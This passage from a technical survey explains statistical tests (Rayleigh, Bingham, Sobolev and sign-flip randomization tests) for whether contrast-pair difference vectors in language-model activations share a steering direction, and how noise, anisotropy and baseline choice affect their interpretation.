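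Even with few pairs, the test can detect a small departure from an even spread. With six pairs in 4,096 dimensions, an $\bar R$ of 0.45 gives a standardized statistic of almost 10, although an even spread would give an $\bar R$ of 0.41. The statistic is this large because evenly spread vectors in that many dimensions give nearly the same $\bar R$ every time.

A failure to reject is more informative than a rejection. If the 250 vectors in the example were independent draws and the statistic stayed below 1.645, a $\rho$ above roughly 0.017 would be implausible. The Rayleigh test is therefore better at ruling out a shared direction than at showing that a useful one exists.

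### What is proved about its power

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects when the null hypothesis is false. Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2015), in *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives*, worked it out for the Rayleigh test when $n$ and $p$ are both large. They write the true concentration as

$$\kappa = \tau\,\frac{p^{3/4}}{\sqrt n}$$

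and show that the power at the 5 percent level approaches $1 - \Phi(1.645 - \tau^2/\sqrt 2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Concentrations that grow more slowly than $p^{3/4}/\sqrt n$ become undetectable.

They also prove that, among tests whose result doesn't change when all the vectors are rotated together, none has higher power in the limit against weak von Mises-Fisher alternatives. This restriction is reasonable when the direction isn't known beforehand. For other distributions that are symmetric around a mean direction, they derive the same power under mild conditions but only conjecture that the test is optimal. In simulations with 30, 100 or 400 vectors in as many dimensions, the rejection rates closely matched the formula.

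In our example, $p^{3/4}/\sqrt n = 512/15.8 \approx 32$. A concentration $\kappa$ of 32 gives 17 percent power, and one of about 61 gives 80 percent. At $\kappa = 61$, the typical difference vector is 89.2 degrees from the mean direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\kappa$ would be only slightly higher than for an even spread, around 267 compared with 260.

The smallest detectable $\kappa$ rises with the dimension, but the smallest detectable $\rho$, which is roughly $\kappa/p$, falls in proportion to $1/(\sqrt n\, p^{1/4})$, so less agreement is enough to reject uniformity in a wider model. A fixed $\kappa$ becomes harder to detect as dimensions are added. Ebner, García-Portugués and Verdebout (2025), in *High-dimensional Sobolev tests on hyperspheres*, simulated samples of 200 vectors with $\kappa = 5$ and applied a test that combines directions with lengths. It rejected 81 percent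 of the samples in 100 dimensions but only 6 percent in 1,000, which is about the false-alarm rate.

A researcher who already has a candidate direction $\theta$ can run a much more powerful test. The right statistic is $\sqrt{np}$ times the average of the cosines $u_i \cdot \theta$, and in our example the test rejects once that average exceeds 0.0016. The concentration needed for 80 percent power drops from 61 to about 10. This test would suit someone who has a refusal vector from one dataset and wants to know whether the difference vectors from another dataset tend to point toward it. The candidate has to come from separate data, though. As Cutting and colleagues point out, using the mean direction of the same vectors as $\theta$ gives the square root of the Rayleigh statistic, so the test is the Rayleigh test again.

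### Opposite clusters and the Bingham test

Suppose 125 difference vectors point in one direction and 125 in exactly the opposite one. They are very far from evenly spread, but they cancel, so $\bar R$ is 0 and the Rayleigh test does not reject. The standardized statistic is $-\sqrt{p/2} \approx -45$, its lowest possible value. Chance would not produce a value this low, but the test rejects only for large positive values.

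If each vector instead joined one of the two clusters at random, the counts would usually be a little unequal and the test would reject about 30 percent of the time. Adding more pairs wouldn't raise that rate, because the imbalance that chance produces grows no faster than the noise the test allows for.

Deliberately balancing the answer letters causes a milder version of this problem, because the test assumes independent draws. If the letter accounts for half of each difference vector's squared length, and exactly half of the myopic answers are B, the letter components cancel more completely than they would under independent draws. This lowers $\bar c$ by 0.002, or 23 standard deviations, which would hide a real shared component that raised $\bar c$ by 0.001.

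The Bingham test, from 1974, avoids the cancellation by squaring the cosines, so that opposite vectors count as agreeing. Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2022), in *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres*, write its standardized form as

$$\frac{p}{n}\sum_{i<j}\Big[(u_i\cdot u_j)^2 - \frac1p\Big]$$

Under an even spread, this statistic also approaches a standard normal distribution as $n$ and $p$ grow, however fast one grows relative to the other. In our example, the test rejects an even spread when the average squared cosine is about 1.3 percent above $1/4096$. For the two opposite clusters, every squared cosine is 1 and the statistic is around 510,000. The classical version of the test compares the matrix of average products, $\frac1n\sum_i u_iu_i^\top$, with the value $I/p$ expected from an even spread, and uses a chi-squared distribution with $p(p+1)/2 - 1$ degrees of freedom,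 or 8,390,655 in our example.

Cutting and colleagues prove that the Rayleigh test cannot reliably detect distributions in which opposite directions are equally likely, however extreme they are, while the Bingham test can detect these and ordinary von Mises-Fisher distributions. But the Bingham test is less sensitive to the latter than the Rayleigh test. Their formula for the statistic's mean implies that, in our example, the Bingham test would need a $\kappa$ of roughly 190 for 80 percent power, about three times what the Rayleigh test needs. To detect a single axis along which the vectors point both ways, the Bingham test would need that axis to hold about ten times its even share of the variance. Axes are harder to find in high dimensions. For the standard bell-shaped distribution around an axis, they prove that no test can detect the axis at concentrations of a lower order than the Bingham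 test requires, under conditions on how $n$ and $p$ grow.

A rejection from the Bingham test is also hard to interpret. According to *On the power of axial tests of uniformity on spheres* (2019), the test effectively measures how much the eigenvalues of that matrix vary, and treats them all alike. It therefore responds the same way whether the vectors gather along an axis or avoid it. It would also reject if the difference vectors were spread evenly over half of the 4,096 dimensions and had no component in the other half, even though there would be no special axis to steer along.

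### The closest pair

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, studied a statistic that ignores all the pairs except one. They take the smallest angle $\Theta_{\min}$ between any two of the vectors and derive how small it would be by chance. When $\log n$ is small compared with $\sqrt p$, as it is here, the quantity

$$y = p\cos^2\Theta_{\min} - 4\log n + \log\log n$$

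approximately follows a distribution whose cumulative function is $\exp\!\big(-e^{-y/2}/(4\sqrt{2\pi})\big)$. In our example, the closest two of 250 evenly spread vectors would typically be 86.4 degrees apart, and the test would reject below about 85.8 degrees. Paindaveine and Verdebout mention a practical drawback, which is that the null distribution depends on how $n$ and $p$ grow relative to each other. The Rayleigh test has no such problem.

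This packing test detects a few close pairs that the averages would dilute. If a researcher accidentally included the same question twice, the test would certainly reject uniformity. But it is poor at detecting a weak direction that all the vectors share, because that shifts every cosine slightly and hardly changes the largest one.

To compare the three tests, we can calculate how often each would reject at the 5 percent level for five artificial patterns, again with 250 vectors in 4,096 dimensions:

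| Pattern | Rayleigh | Bingham | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shared direction, average cosine 0.001 | nearly 100% | 13% | 7% |
| Two tight, opposite clusters of 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Even spread over only 2,048 dimensions | 12% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Each vector along a random coordinate axis, with a random sign | 5% | 49% | 98% |
| Even spread, except that two vectors are identical | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

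The vectors share a direction only in the first pattern, and the Rayleigh test is the only one of the three that detects it reliably. The other two tests mostly reject an even spread for reasons that would not help with steering. They are still useful for checking the data, particularly for duplicated questions.

The fourth pattern resembles a behavior with a separate direction for almost every question. The average squared cosine is $1/4096$, exactly as for an even spread, so whether the Bingham test rejects depends on how many vectors lie along the same axis. A milder version of this happens when the coordinates are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are fairly common. A few coordinates then dominate each vector, and most pairs of vectors remain nearly perpendicular while an occasional pair lines up. Jiang and Pham (2025) study the tests in that setting in *Asymptotic analysis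 of high-dimensional uniformity tests under heavy-tailed alternatives*.

### Sobolev tests

The Rayleigh and Bingham tests belong to one family, the Sobolev tests. Their general statistic is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k\ge 1} v_k^2\,h_k(u_i\cdot u_j)$$

where $h_k$ is a particular polynomial of degree $k$ in the cosine and the weights $v_k$ determine how much each degree counts. Using only degree 1 gives the Rayleigh test, and using only degree 2 gives the Bingham test. Higher degrees respond to finer patterns. Suppose, for example, that the wind at some airport came equally often from the north, east, south and west, and never from anywhere in between. Degrees 1, 2 and 3 would show nothing unusual, but degree 4 would.

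A Sobolev test with a positive weight on every degree can detect any departure from an even spread, given enough data. *Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere* (2026) notes that a test with finitely many degrees always misses some departures. One remedy is to choose the number of degrees from the data. Jupp (2008), in *Data-driven Sobolev tests of uniformity on compact Riemannian manifolds*, proved that such a test eventually detects every departure as the sample grows. If the vectors are evenly spread, the test almost always selects only degree 1 in large samples.

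That guarantee holds for a fixed dimension, but tests can lose power in high dimensions. Ebner and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, Sobolev statistics approach a normal distribution when the directions are spread evenly, however fast $n$ and $p$ grow relative to each other. They also considered von Mises-Fisher alternatives that the Rayleigh test can only just detect, and found that tests using any other single degree have no power against them. Even a test that simply adds the Bingham statistic to the Rayleigh statistic has no power against these alternatives.

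The reason is that degree $k$ covers about $p^k/k!$ separate patterns, and each pattern contributes noise. In our example, degree 1 covers 4,096 patterns and degree 2 covers 8.4 million. If both degrees get the same weight, the noise from degree 2 hides the signal from degree 1. A standardized Rayleigh statistic of 10 would add only about 0.2 to the standardized total.

Ebner and colleagues show that the weights on higher degrees must shrink as the dimension grows. One choice that satisfies their condition amounts to dividing each component by its own standard deviation before adding. The same Rayleigh statistic of 10 would then contribute about 7. A combined test is therefore possible with a moderate loss of sensitivity, but a researcher who applied a textbook formula with equal weights to a language model's activations could miss a shared direction that the Rayleigh test detects easily.

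### Testing the scatter around the mean

Ebner and colleagues also describe a use of these tests that is more relevant to steering. To check whether vectors scatter symmetrically around a direction $\theta$, they remove each vector's component along $\theta$, rescale what is left to unit length, and test whether the results spread evenly over the remaining dimensions. This bears on the claim that difference vectors vary only by noise around their mean, because the von Mises-Fisher distribution has this symmetry.

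In the toy example where the answer letter and the behavior contribute equally, removing the mean direction leaves two opposite clusters. The Bingham test would detect these clusters, which the Rayleigh test would miss.

However, the theory assumes that $\theta$ is known, and a researcher would normally have to estimate it. If the estimate is the mean direction of the same vectors, the leftover components must add up to zero before rescaling. With 250 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, that constraint alone would push the standardized Bingham statistic to about 8, even for data that followed a von Mises-Fisher distribution. The researcher should therefore set the cutoff by drawing many samples from the fitted distribution, estimating the mean direction in each, and computing the statistic each time. The toy example's statistic, which is in the hundreds of thousands, would still exceed that cutoff.

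### Uses outside steering research

None of the steering studies described so far ran any of these tests on difference vectors. They report cosine similarities, so the figures given here for difference vectors are calculations, not measurements on a model. Most of the evidence about how the tests perform comes from proofs and simulated vectors. A July 2026 revision of the work by Ebner and colleagues applies their theory to test whether the cosmic microwave background follows a high-dimensional normal distribution. In machine learning, *Learning with Hyperspherical Uniformity* (2021) uses uniformity statistics as inspiration for training objectives that push vectors apart.

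Anyone can fill this gap for the Rayleigh test by computing the statistic from a published average pairwise cosine, as long as the study also gives the number of pairs and the width of the model. An average cosine of just 0.01 over 500 pairs, the number Braun used per dataset when measuring lengths, would give a standardized value of 226 in 4,096 dimensions.

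## What should the result be compared with?

An even spread over the sphere is the easiest baseline to beat. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so even unrelated difference vectors may agree more than evenly spread ones would. Other null distributions preserve more of the data, and each rules out a different alternative explanation:

| Null distribution | How to draw from it | What beating it rules out |
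|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Pick any direction in the whole space | Any direction would have done as well |
| Random directions within the leading principal components | Pick a direction among the few along which activations vary most | Any direction in which the model is very active would have done as well |
| Sign-randomized difference vectors | Flip the sign of each difference vector at random and average again | The same pairs with meaningless labels would have done as well |
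| Shuffled pairings | Keep the embeddings (vectors that each summarize a text) and the lists of attributes, but match them at random | The embeddings would have fitted any labels as well |

Almost any agreement between directions can look impressive when compared with random directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared a language model's activations when a prompt described the speaker as reckless with those when it described the speaker as cautious. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarized the differences with four directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets from different areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, 657 times as much as random sets would. But when Nadaf contrasted writing styles instead of personas, the overlap between areas was 0.80. The factor of 657 is therefore weak evidence of anything special about personas.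 A better test compared the persona directions with the style directions, which overlapped by only 0.18.

### A sign-flip test on R̄

For contrast pairs, the natural null hypothesis is that the labels carry no information. In that case it would not matter which member of a pair we called positive, and swapping the two members only reverses the sign of the difference vector. So we can flip the sign of each unit vector with probability one half, recompute $\bar R$, and repeat this $B$ times:

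$$n\bar R_\varepsilon^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\,u_i\cdot u_j, \qquad \hat P = \frac{1+\#\{\text{draws with } \bar R_\varepsilon \ge \bar R\}}{B+1}$$

Here each $\varepsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\hat P$ is the p-value. Majumdar and Chatterjee (2021), in *Generalized Multivariate Signs for Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing in High Dimensions*, describe this test for the average pairwise cosine $\bar c$, which gives the same p-value as $\bar R$. They tried it on simulated data, handwritten digits and genetic data, but not on language models. The test takes little compute because the cosines are computed only once, and each draw just changes some of their signs. With 250 pairs, there are 31,125 cosines.

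Flipping a vector's sign leaves it on the same line, so the null distribution depends on how the activations are spread. Across random sign flips, the standard deviation of $\bar c$ is the root-mean-square cosine divided by $\sqrt{31{,}125}$. For evenly spread vectors, this is 0.00009, as in the Rayleigh test. If the cosines between unrelated difference vectors were typically around 0.1 or −0.1, it would be about 0.0006, and the cutoff would rise accordingly.

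The test assumes that if the null hypothesis is true, the transformation does not change the distribution of the data. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) calls this assumption the randomization hypothesis; it is also often called exchangeability. For sign flips on independent pairs, it means that $u_i$ and $-u_i$ are equally likely. Under this assumption, the test has the correct false-alarm rate for any number of pairs and any test statistic.

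Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how the researcher built the pairs:

- If the myopic answer were always B, the shared "B rather than A" component would make this test reject too. Assigning the letters at random avoids this.
- If the letters are exactly balanced, random flips upset the balance. The shuffled values of $\bar R$ are then too large and the test can miss weak agreement. One remedy is to average each difference vector from an "A" question with one from a "B" question before scaling to unit length, which leaves 125 vectors to flip.
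- If the 250 questions came from ten templates, the vectors from one template should be flipped together. That leaves $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sign patterns, and since flipping everything doesn't change $\bar R$, the p-value can't fall below $1/512$, or about 0.002.

The null hypothesis is also stricter than "the steering vector is zero". Suppose nine out of ten difference vectors have length 1 and point in one direction, and the rest have length 9 and point in the opposite direction. The steering vector is exactly zero, but $\bar R$ is 0.8 and the test rejects the null hypothesis.

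A behavior can pass this test without being encoded as a single direction, because passing only shows that the difference vectors agree more under the real labels than under random ones. Suppose a behavior consisted of ten unrelated sub-behaviors, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, and that 25 of the 250 difference vectors pointed along each direction. $\bar R$ would be 0.32, compared with about 0.06 after random flips, and the p-value would be as small as the number of draws allows. Yet the steering vector would lie 72 degrees from each of the ten directions.

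### SteerCheck

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) applied sign randomization to the effect of steering instead of to $\bar R$. They used contrast pairs to build a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two fixed answers on 128 test questions. Then they did the same with 320 directions from each of three null distributions: random directions, random directions within the top eight principal components, and sign-randomized difference vectors.

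Like Sadeghi and Becker, Luo and colleagues compared the vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. Giving the vectors equal length wouldn't have ensured this, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues measured the change with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which they kept between 0.09 and 0.11.

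The real vector's average effect was 4.23, in units of log-odds between the two answers. The table shows how the null distributions compared:

| Null distribution | Standard deviation of cosines with the real vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Draws matching the real effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Leading principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
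| Sign-randomized | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance for p-values adjusted for the three comparisons. By that threshold, the steering vector beat the first two baselines but narrowly failed to beat the third. An initial run with 100 draws could not have met the threshold, because its smallest possible adjusted p-value was $3/101$, or about 0.03.

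The full test also required the vector to help consistently, so a second statistic, the seventh-smallest effect among the 128 test questions, had to beat all three baselines too. That effect was −1.5, which means the vector moved at least seven questions the wrong way, and it did not beat any of the baselines. Luo and colleagues caution that they did not measure how often this part of the test would detect a real effect, so the failure is weak evidence that no consistent effect exists.

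Positive controls showed that a steering vector can pass the full test. A vector for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B. Each control used 512 test items and 999 draws per baseline.

The controls are less reassuring about the sign-randomized comparison than they look, because they used a different version of it. Luo and colleagues assigned exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 pairs, rather than flipping each sign independently. Any component that all pairs share equally then cancels completely, which should leave the shuffled vectors much less aligned with the real one. The theorem that guarantees the false-alarm rate also doesn't cover this version, because it requires the original labeling, in which every sign is positive, to be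 one of the possible draws. None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure from exchangeability.

### Why relabeled vectors still point the same way

All four sign-randomized vectors that matched the real one had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. Random labels had produced near-copies of the steering vector. To see why this happens so often, write $\hat s$ for the steering vector scaled to unit length, and consider a sign-randomized vector

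$$v_\varepsilon = \frac1n\sum_i \varepsilon_i d_i$$

Its component along $\hat s$ is the average of the numbers $\varepsilon_i\,(d_i\cdot\hat s)$. The random signs make the expected value 0, and the standard deviation is $\text{rms}(d_i\cdot\hat s)/\sqrt n$, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The length of $v_\varepsilon$ also shrinks with more pairs, and is typically about $\text{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)/\sqrt n$. The cosine is the component divided by the length, so the factors of $\sqrt n$ cancel:

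$$\text{sd}\big(\cos(v_\varepsilon, s)\big) \approx A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i\cdot\hat s)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

For the sycophancy vector, $A$ was 0.606 and the measured spread was 0.577. Luo and colleagues computed $A$ for 21 combinations of model, behavior and layer, all from two series of Qwen models. $A$ ranged from 0.42 to 0.98 and predicted the simulated spread with an average error of 0.075. Anyone with the stored activations can calculate $A$ without running the model again.

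If all the difference vectors have the same length, $A^2$ equals $\bar R^2$ plus the variance of their cosines with the steering vector, so $A$ is never smaller than $\bar R$. The better the difference vectors agree, the more the sign-randomized vectors resemble the real steering vector. In our example with $\bar R = 0.5$, if the rest of each difference vector scatters over many dimensions, the cosines between the sign-randomized vectors and the real one would have a standard deviation of about 0.44, and 16 percent would be above 0.5. These figures would be the same with 25,000 pairs instead of 250.

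More pairs make the relabeled vectors shorter. A typical sign-randomized average of unit vectors would have length 0.06 with 250 pairs and 0.006 with 25,000, while the real average stayed at 0.5. The sign-flip test on $\bar R$ compares these lengths, so extra pairs make it more powerful. SteerCheck scales every vector up to the same strength before steering, so the vectors differ only in direction.

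### What the randomization test can distinguish

A high $A$ limits the randomization test's ability to separate the steering vector from similar directions, but it doesn't make the test invalid. If the labels were exchangeable, the p-value of 0.016 would still correctly describe how often random labels do as well as the real ones. Pooling all 960 draws, Luo and colleagues found that vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 percent of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.9 had 97 percent. A test that draws many such vectors can't easily separate them from the real one, however well the real one works.

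The test is valid only if exchangeability holds, which can't be checked with $A$. Exchangeability is doubtful in this dataset because the positive answers all began with "No" and the negative ones with "Yes". The difference vectors could therefore share a component that reflects only the opening word, just as they could share one for the answer letter when the myopic answer is always B.

Averaging over a null distribution can also hide the alignment. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with three baselines at 109 combinations of settings: random directions of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels, and directions with matched KL divergence. The steering vectors had an average gain of 0.124, while all three baselines averaged near zero. But if the shuffled vectors were as likely to point toward the real one as away from it, their effects would largely cancel in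 the average even if each was strong. The study avoided this problem by also counting how often the real vector beat the top 2.5 percent of each baseline, but it drew only 20 directions per baseline.

Even a clear pass would not show that the steering vector was the only direction that worked. Luo and colleagues constructed directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behavior score, the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest. The real vector had a cosine of 0.15 with the gradient and an effect of 4.23. Constructed directions with a cosine of 0.20 had a slightly larger average effect, 4.27. If the rest of each constructed direction was random, its cosine with the real vector would have been about 0.03, so directions nearly perpendicular to the real vector could steer about as well.

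The labels may also track something other than the intended behavior. In a follow-up with 64 facts, Luo and colleagues tested the vectors both when the user was wrong about a fact and when the user was right. They used two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it lowered that score when the user was right, as one would expect from a vector for contradicting the user. Shuffling the signs could not have revealed this, because a vector for contradiction depends on the labels just as a vector for honesty does.

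### Shuffling attributes among texts

Sign flips need contrast pairs. For texts with several attributes each, the equivalent is to shuffle which text goes with which list of attributes. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used this in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* to test a different claim about linearity, that an embedding is roughly the sum of one vector per attribute.

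Their main dataset had 2,458 sentences from conversations with digital assistants, such as a request for an adventure movie at a particular theater. Each sentence had three or four labels from a list of 47, such as "genre" or "location", in 90 different combinations. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each combination, left one combination out, estimated a vector for every label from the others, and added up the relevant vectors to predict the missing embedding. They compared the results with 100 random shuffles:

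| Model | Cosine with true embedding | Same, shuffled | True embedding among five nearest | Same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |
| BERT before training | 0.988 | 0.988 | 44% | not reported |

The cosines can be interpreted only by comparison with the shuffled baseline. The highest cosine comes from an untrained network, whose embeddings are so alike that any labels predict them. After 20,000 training steps, the cosine had fallen to 0.88 and the shuffled value to 0.77, so the gap between them had grown from almost nothing to 0.11. The raw cosine alone would make the model look less linear after training.

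In Guo and colleagues' test, the untrained network placed the true embedding among the five nearest 44 percent of the time, while guessing among 90 would succeed about 6 percent of the time. This complicates their conclusion that the untrained model's embeddings do not capture relationships between concepts. The network probably beat chance because sentences with the same labels share words, and even an untrained network gives the same word the same starting vector. A label can therefore matter without the model having learned anything about the concept behind it.

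A linear description can score higher than every shuffled result and still be poor. When Guo and colleagues predicted word embeddings from the words' roots and suffixes, the average cosine exceeded every shuffled result but was only 0.44. They note that much of the information in those embeddings remained unexplained.

Some researchers shuffle the activations instead of the labels. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffled labels to test whether a classifier could read a distinction from the activations, but for two measures of geometry it shuffled the coordinates of the activations separately in each experimental condition. This removes any correspondence between conditions, including similarities unrelated to the labels, so it is an easier baseline to beat than shuffled labels.

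### Does the steering vector match a known feature?

Shukla compared steering vectors with an independent list of directions, the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of these features with non-negative weights. Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector encodes a concept, its decomposition into these features should contain the one for that concept more often than expected by chance.

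The test covered four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The right feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4 percent of the 950 concepts, or about four. If the dictionary had 16,384 features, a common size for this model, chance would give about 0.12 percent, or about one concept. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer was significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests. Vectors computed directly from activations matched some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

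Shukla presents this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the prediction also requires that the autoencoder has a feature for the concept, that the feature has the right label, and that decomposing a steering vector works. There is independent evidence against the last two assumptions.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the same Gemma model. The autoencoder had learned to rebuild whole activations, which have much larger norms than steering vectors, so its built-in offsets outweighed the vector. When they entered a vector of zeros instead, four of the five most active features were the same. Scaling up the steering vector didn't solve the problem, because subtracting one member of each pair from the other removes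 components shared by all activations, which the offsets are there to cancel.

The autoencoder's weights also cannot be negative, but a steering vector should reduce some features as well as increase others. Of the features active on the contrast pairs, 51 percent were more active on the negative members. The autoencoder can only give such a feature a weight of zero, and it may give a positive weight to an unrelated feature that happens to point the opposite way.

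Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the results. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that, for refusal, this gave the same top two features as an optimization method that fits dictionary directions to the steering vector. Neither method passes the steering vector itself through the autoencoder's encoder, so their agreement doesn't show that this direct decomposition works. Shukla's most effective steering vectors were nearly perpendicular to the matching features. If that result came from comparing directions without using the encoder, the problems with direct decomposition can't explain it.

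Wrong labels might explain why autoencoder features steered poorly in earlier work. Language models usually write the labels from the texts that activate each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead chose and labeled features by how well they predicted the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. On a larger Gemma model, these features steered much better than earlier work had reported, and in some topic areas about as well as a small trained add-on to the model. So a good feature for a concept may exist under a different label. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found only a weak relationship between how interpretable an autoencoder's features were and how well they steered (rank correlation 0.30 across 90 autoencoders).

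The dictionary may also lack the relevant direction. In *finding features in transformers contrastive directions*, mean-difference vectors for language, programming language and gender produced much stronger responses in three models than autoencoder features did. Or the model could encode a concept as a single direction that the dictionary splits among several narrower features.

Shukla's result is therefore good evidence that steering vectors and labeled autoencoder features are different things, but it doesn't refute linearity. A positive control would make such a failure easier to interpret. One could add a known feature's direction to the activations of positive examples, compute a steering vector from the altered pairs, and check whether the test recovers that feature.

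## How do real activations distort the tests?

Noise in real activations can make a behavior with one clear direction look scattered, and an incidental feature of the prompts can make the difference vectors agree even if the behavior has no direction of its own.

### When noise looks like disagreement

Suppose each difference vector is the same vector $v$, of length 1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 4,096 coordinates. By construction, the behavior has exactly one direction. But the noise adds up over the coordinates to a squared length of $4096 \times 0.05^2 = 10.24$. Since it is nearly perpendicular to $v$, the whole difference vector has a squared length of about 11.24, and its cosine with the true direction is

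$$\cos(d_i, v) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 10.24}} \approx 0.30$$

Averaging 250 pairs leaves $v$ unchanged and divides the squared length of the noise by 250:

$$\cos(s, v) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 10.24/250}} \approx 0.98$$

A typical difference vector is therefore 73 degrees from the true direction, while the steering vector is only 11 degrees from it.

$\bar R$ is 0.30 here, close to the 0.32 in the earlier example of ten unrelated sub-behaviors at right angles to one another. The average pairwise cosines are also nearly equal, at 0.089 here and 0.096 there. Yet the steering vector is nearly right here, while in the earlier example it is 72 degrees from every real direction. A low concentration can come from noise rather than several directions, and $\bar R$ alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

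The individual cosines are more informative. In the noise example, nearly all fall between 0.06 and 0.12, but with ten tight clusters they are all close to 0 or 1.

The typical cosine also depends on the model's width. If $v$ and the noise in each coordinate stayed the same but the model had 8,192 dimensions, the cosine would fall from 0.30 to 0.22. So $\bar R$ might be lower in a larger model just because there are more coordinates of noise.

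Computing a direction twice from separate data shows how well noisy pairs determine it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this for 1,036 concepts, splitting each concept's stories into two halves and comparing the resulting vectors. In the noise example, steering vectors from two halves of 125 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.92. The standard correction for using half the data, $2r/(1+r)$, raises this to 0.96. The square root of 0.96 is 0.98, which is the full steering vector's cosine with $v$.

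However, the ten sub-behaviors would score just as high, with a cosine of about 0.93 between halves. Their average is a stable direction even though no single pair points along it. Agreement between halves therefore shows that the mean is well estimated but doesn't show that the behavior has one direction.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures the noise separately, using a signal-to-noise ratio: the squared length of the mean difference divided by the sum of the total variances of the positive and negative activations. If positive and negative activations varied independently, a ratio of $r$ would imply a typical cosine of $\sqrt{r/(1+r)}$. The noise example has $r = 1/10.24$, which gives 0.30 again. But the two activations in a real contrast pair come from the same question, so much of the variation between questions cancels in the subtraction.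 The difference vectors should therefore agree better than this ratio suggests.

### Unequal variance and outlier dimensions

So far, the noise has been equally large in every coordinate. Real activations are anisotropic, meaning that they are spread unevenly.

Part of the distortion comes from a large offset that all activations share. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) measured cosines in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. Two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if they came from the same medium, and 0.65 if one came from text and the other from an image. The offset cancels when we subtract one activation from another, so a cosine of 0.75 can be remarkable between two difference vectors even when it is typical of two activations.

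Unequal variance doesn't cancel, and sometimes a few coordinates cause most of it. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier work on these outlier or "rogue" dimensions, which can reach values in the thousands in large language models and dominate cosine similarity. They may also persist across a network's layers. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) examined the weights of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and found that coordinate 2533 stood out in one set of these weights in all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B.

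To see what this does to cosines, let $\lambda_k$ be the average share of a unit vector's squared length that lies along the $k$-th principal axis. These shares are the eigenvalues of the average of $u u^\top$, and they add up to 1. The effective dimension is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The effective dimension $p_{\text{eff}}$ equals 4,096 if all the shares are equal and 1 if one axis holds everything. For two independent vectors $u$ and $u'$ from the same distribution, the average of $(u\cdot u')^2$ is $\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, so the root-mean-square cosine is $1/\sqrt{p_{\text{eff}}}$. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026) also substitutes effective for actual dimension, in a quite different field.

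A single outlier can greatly reduce the effective dimension. If one of 4,096 coordinates held 10 percent of the squared length and the others shared the rest equally, the effective dimension would be 98.

Two recent studies measured how uneven the spread is:

- Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied the vectors that each layer of Llama 3.1 8B adds to the activation. In the layers they focused on, 500 to 800 of the 4,096 principal components held 80 percent of the variance. Vectors from adjacent layers at different tokens had cosines with a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected from an even spread. That corresponds to an effective dimension of about 940.
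- Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, applied the formula to the covariance of whole activations in small 12-layer models. Out of 768 dimensions, the effective dimension was about 10 in the middle of the network and 70 or more at the last layer.

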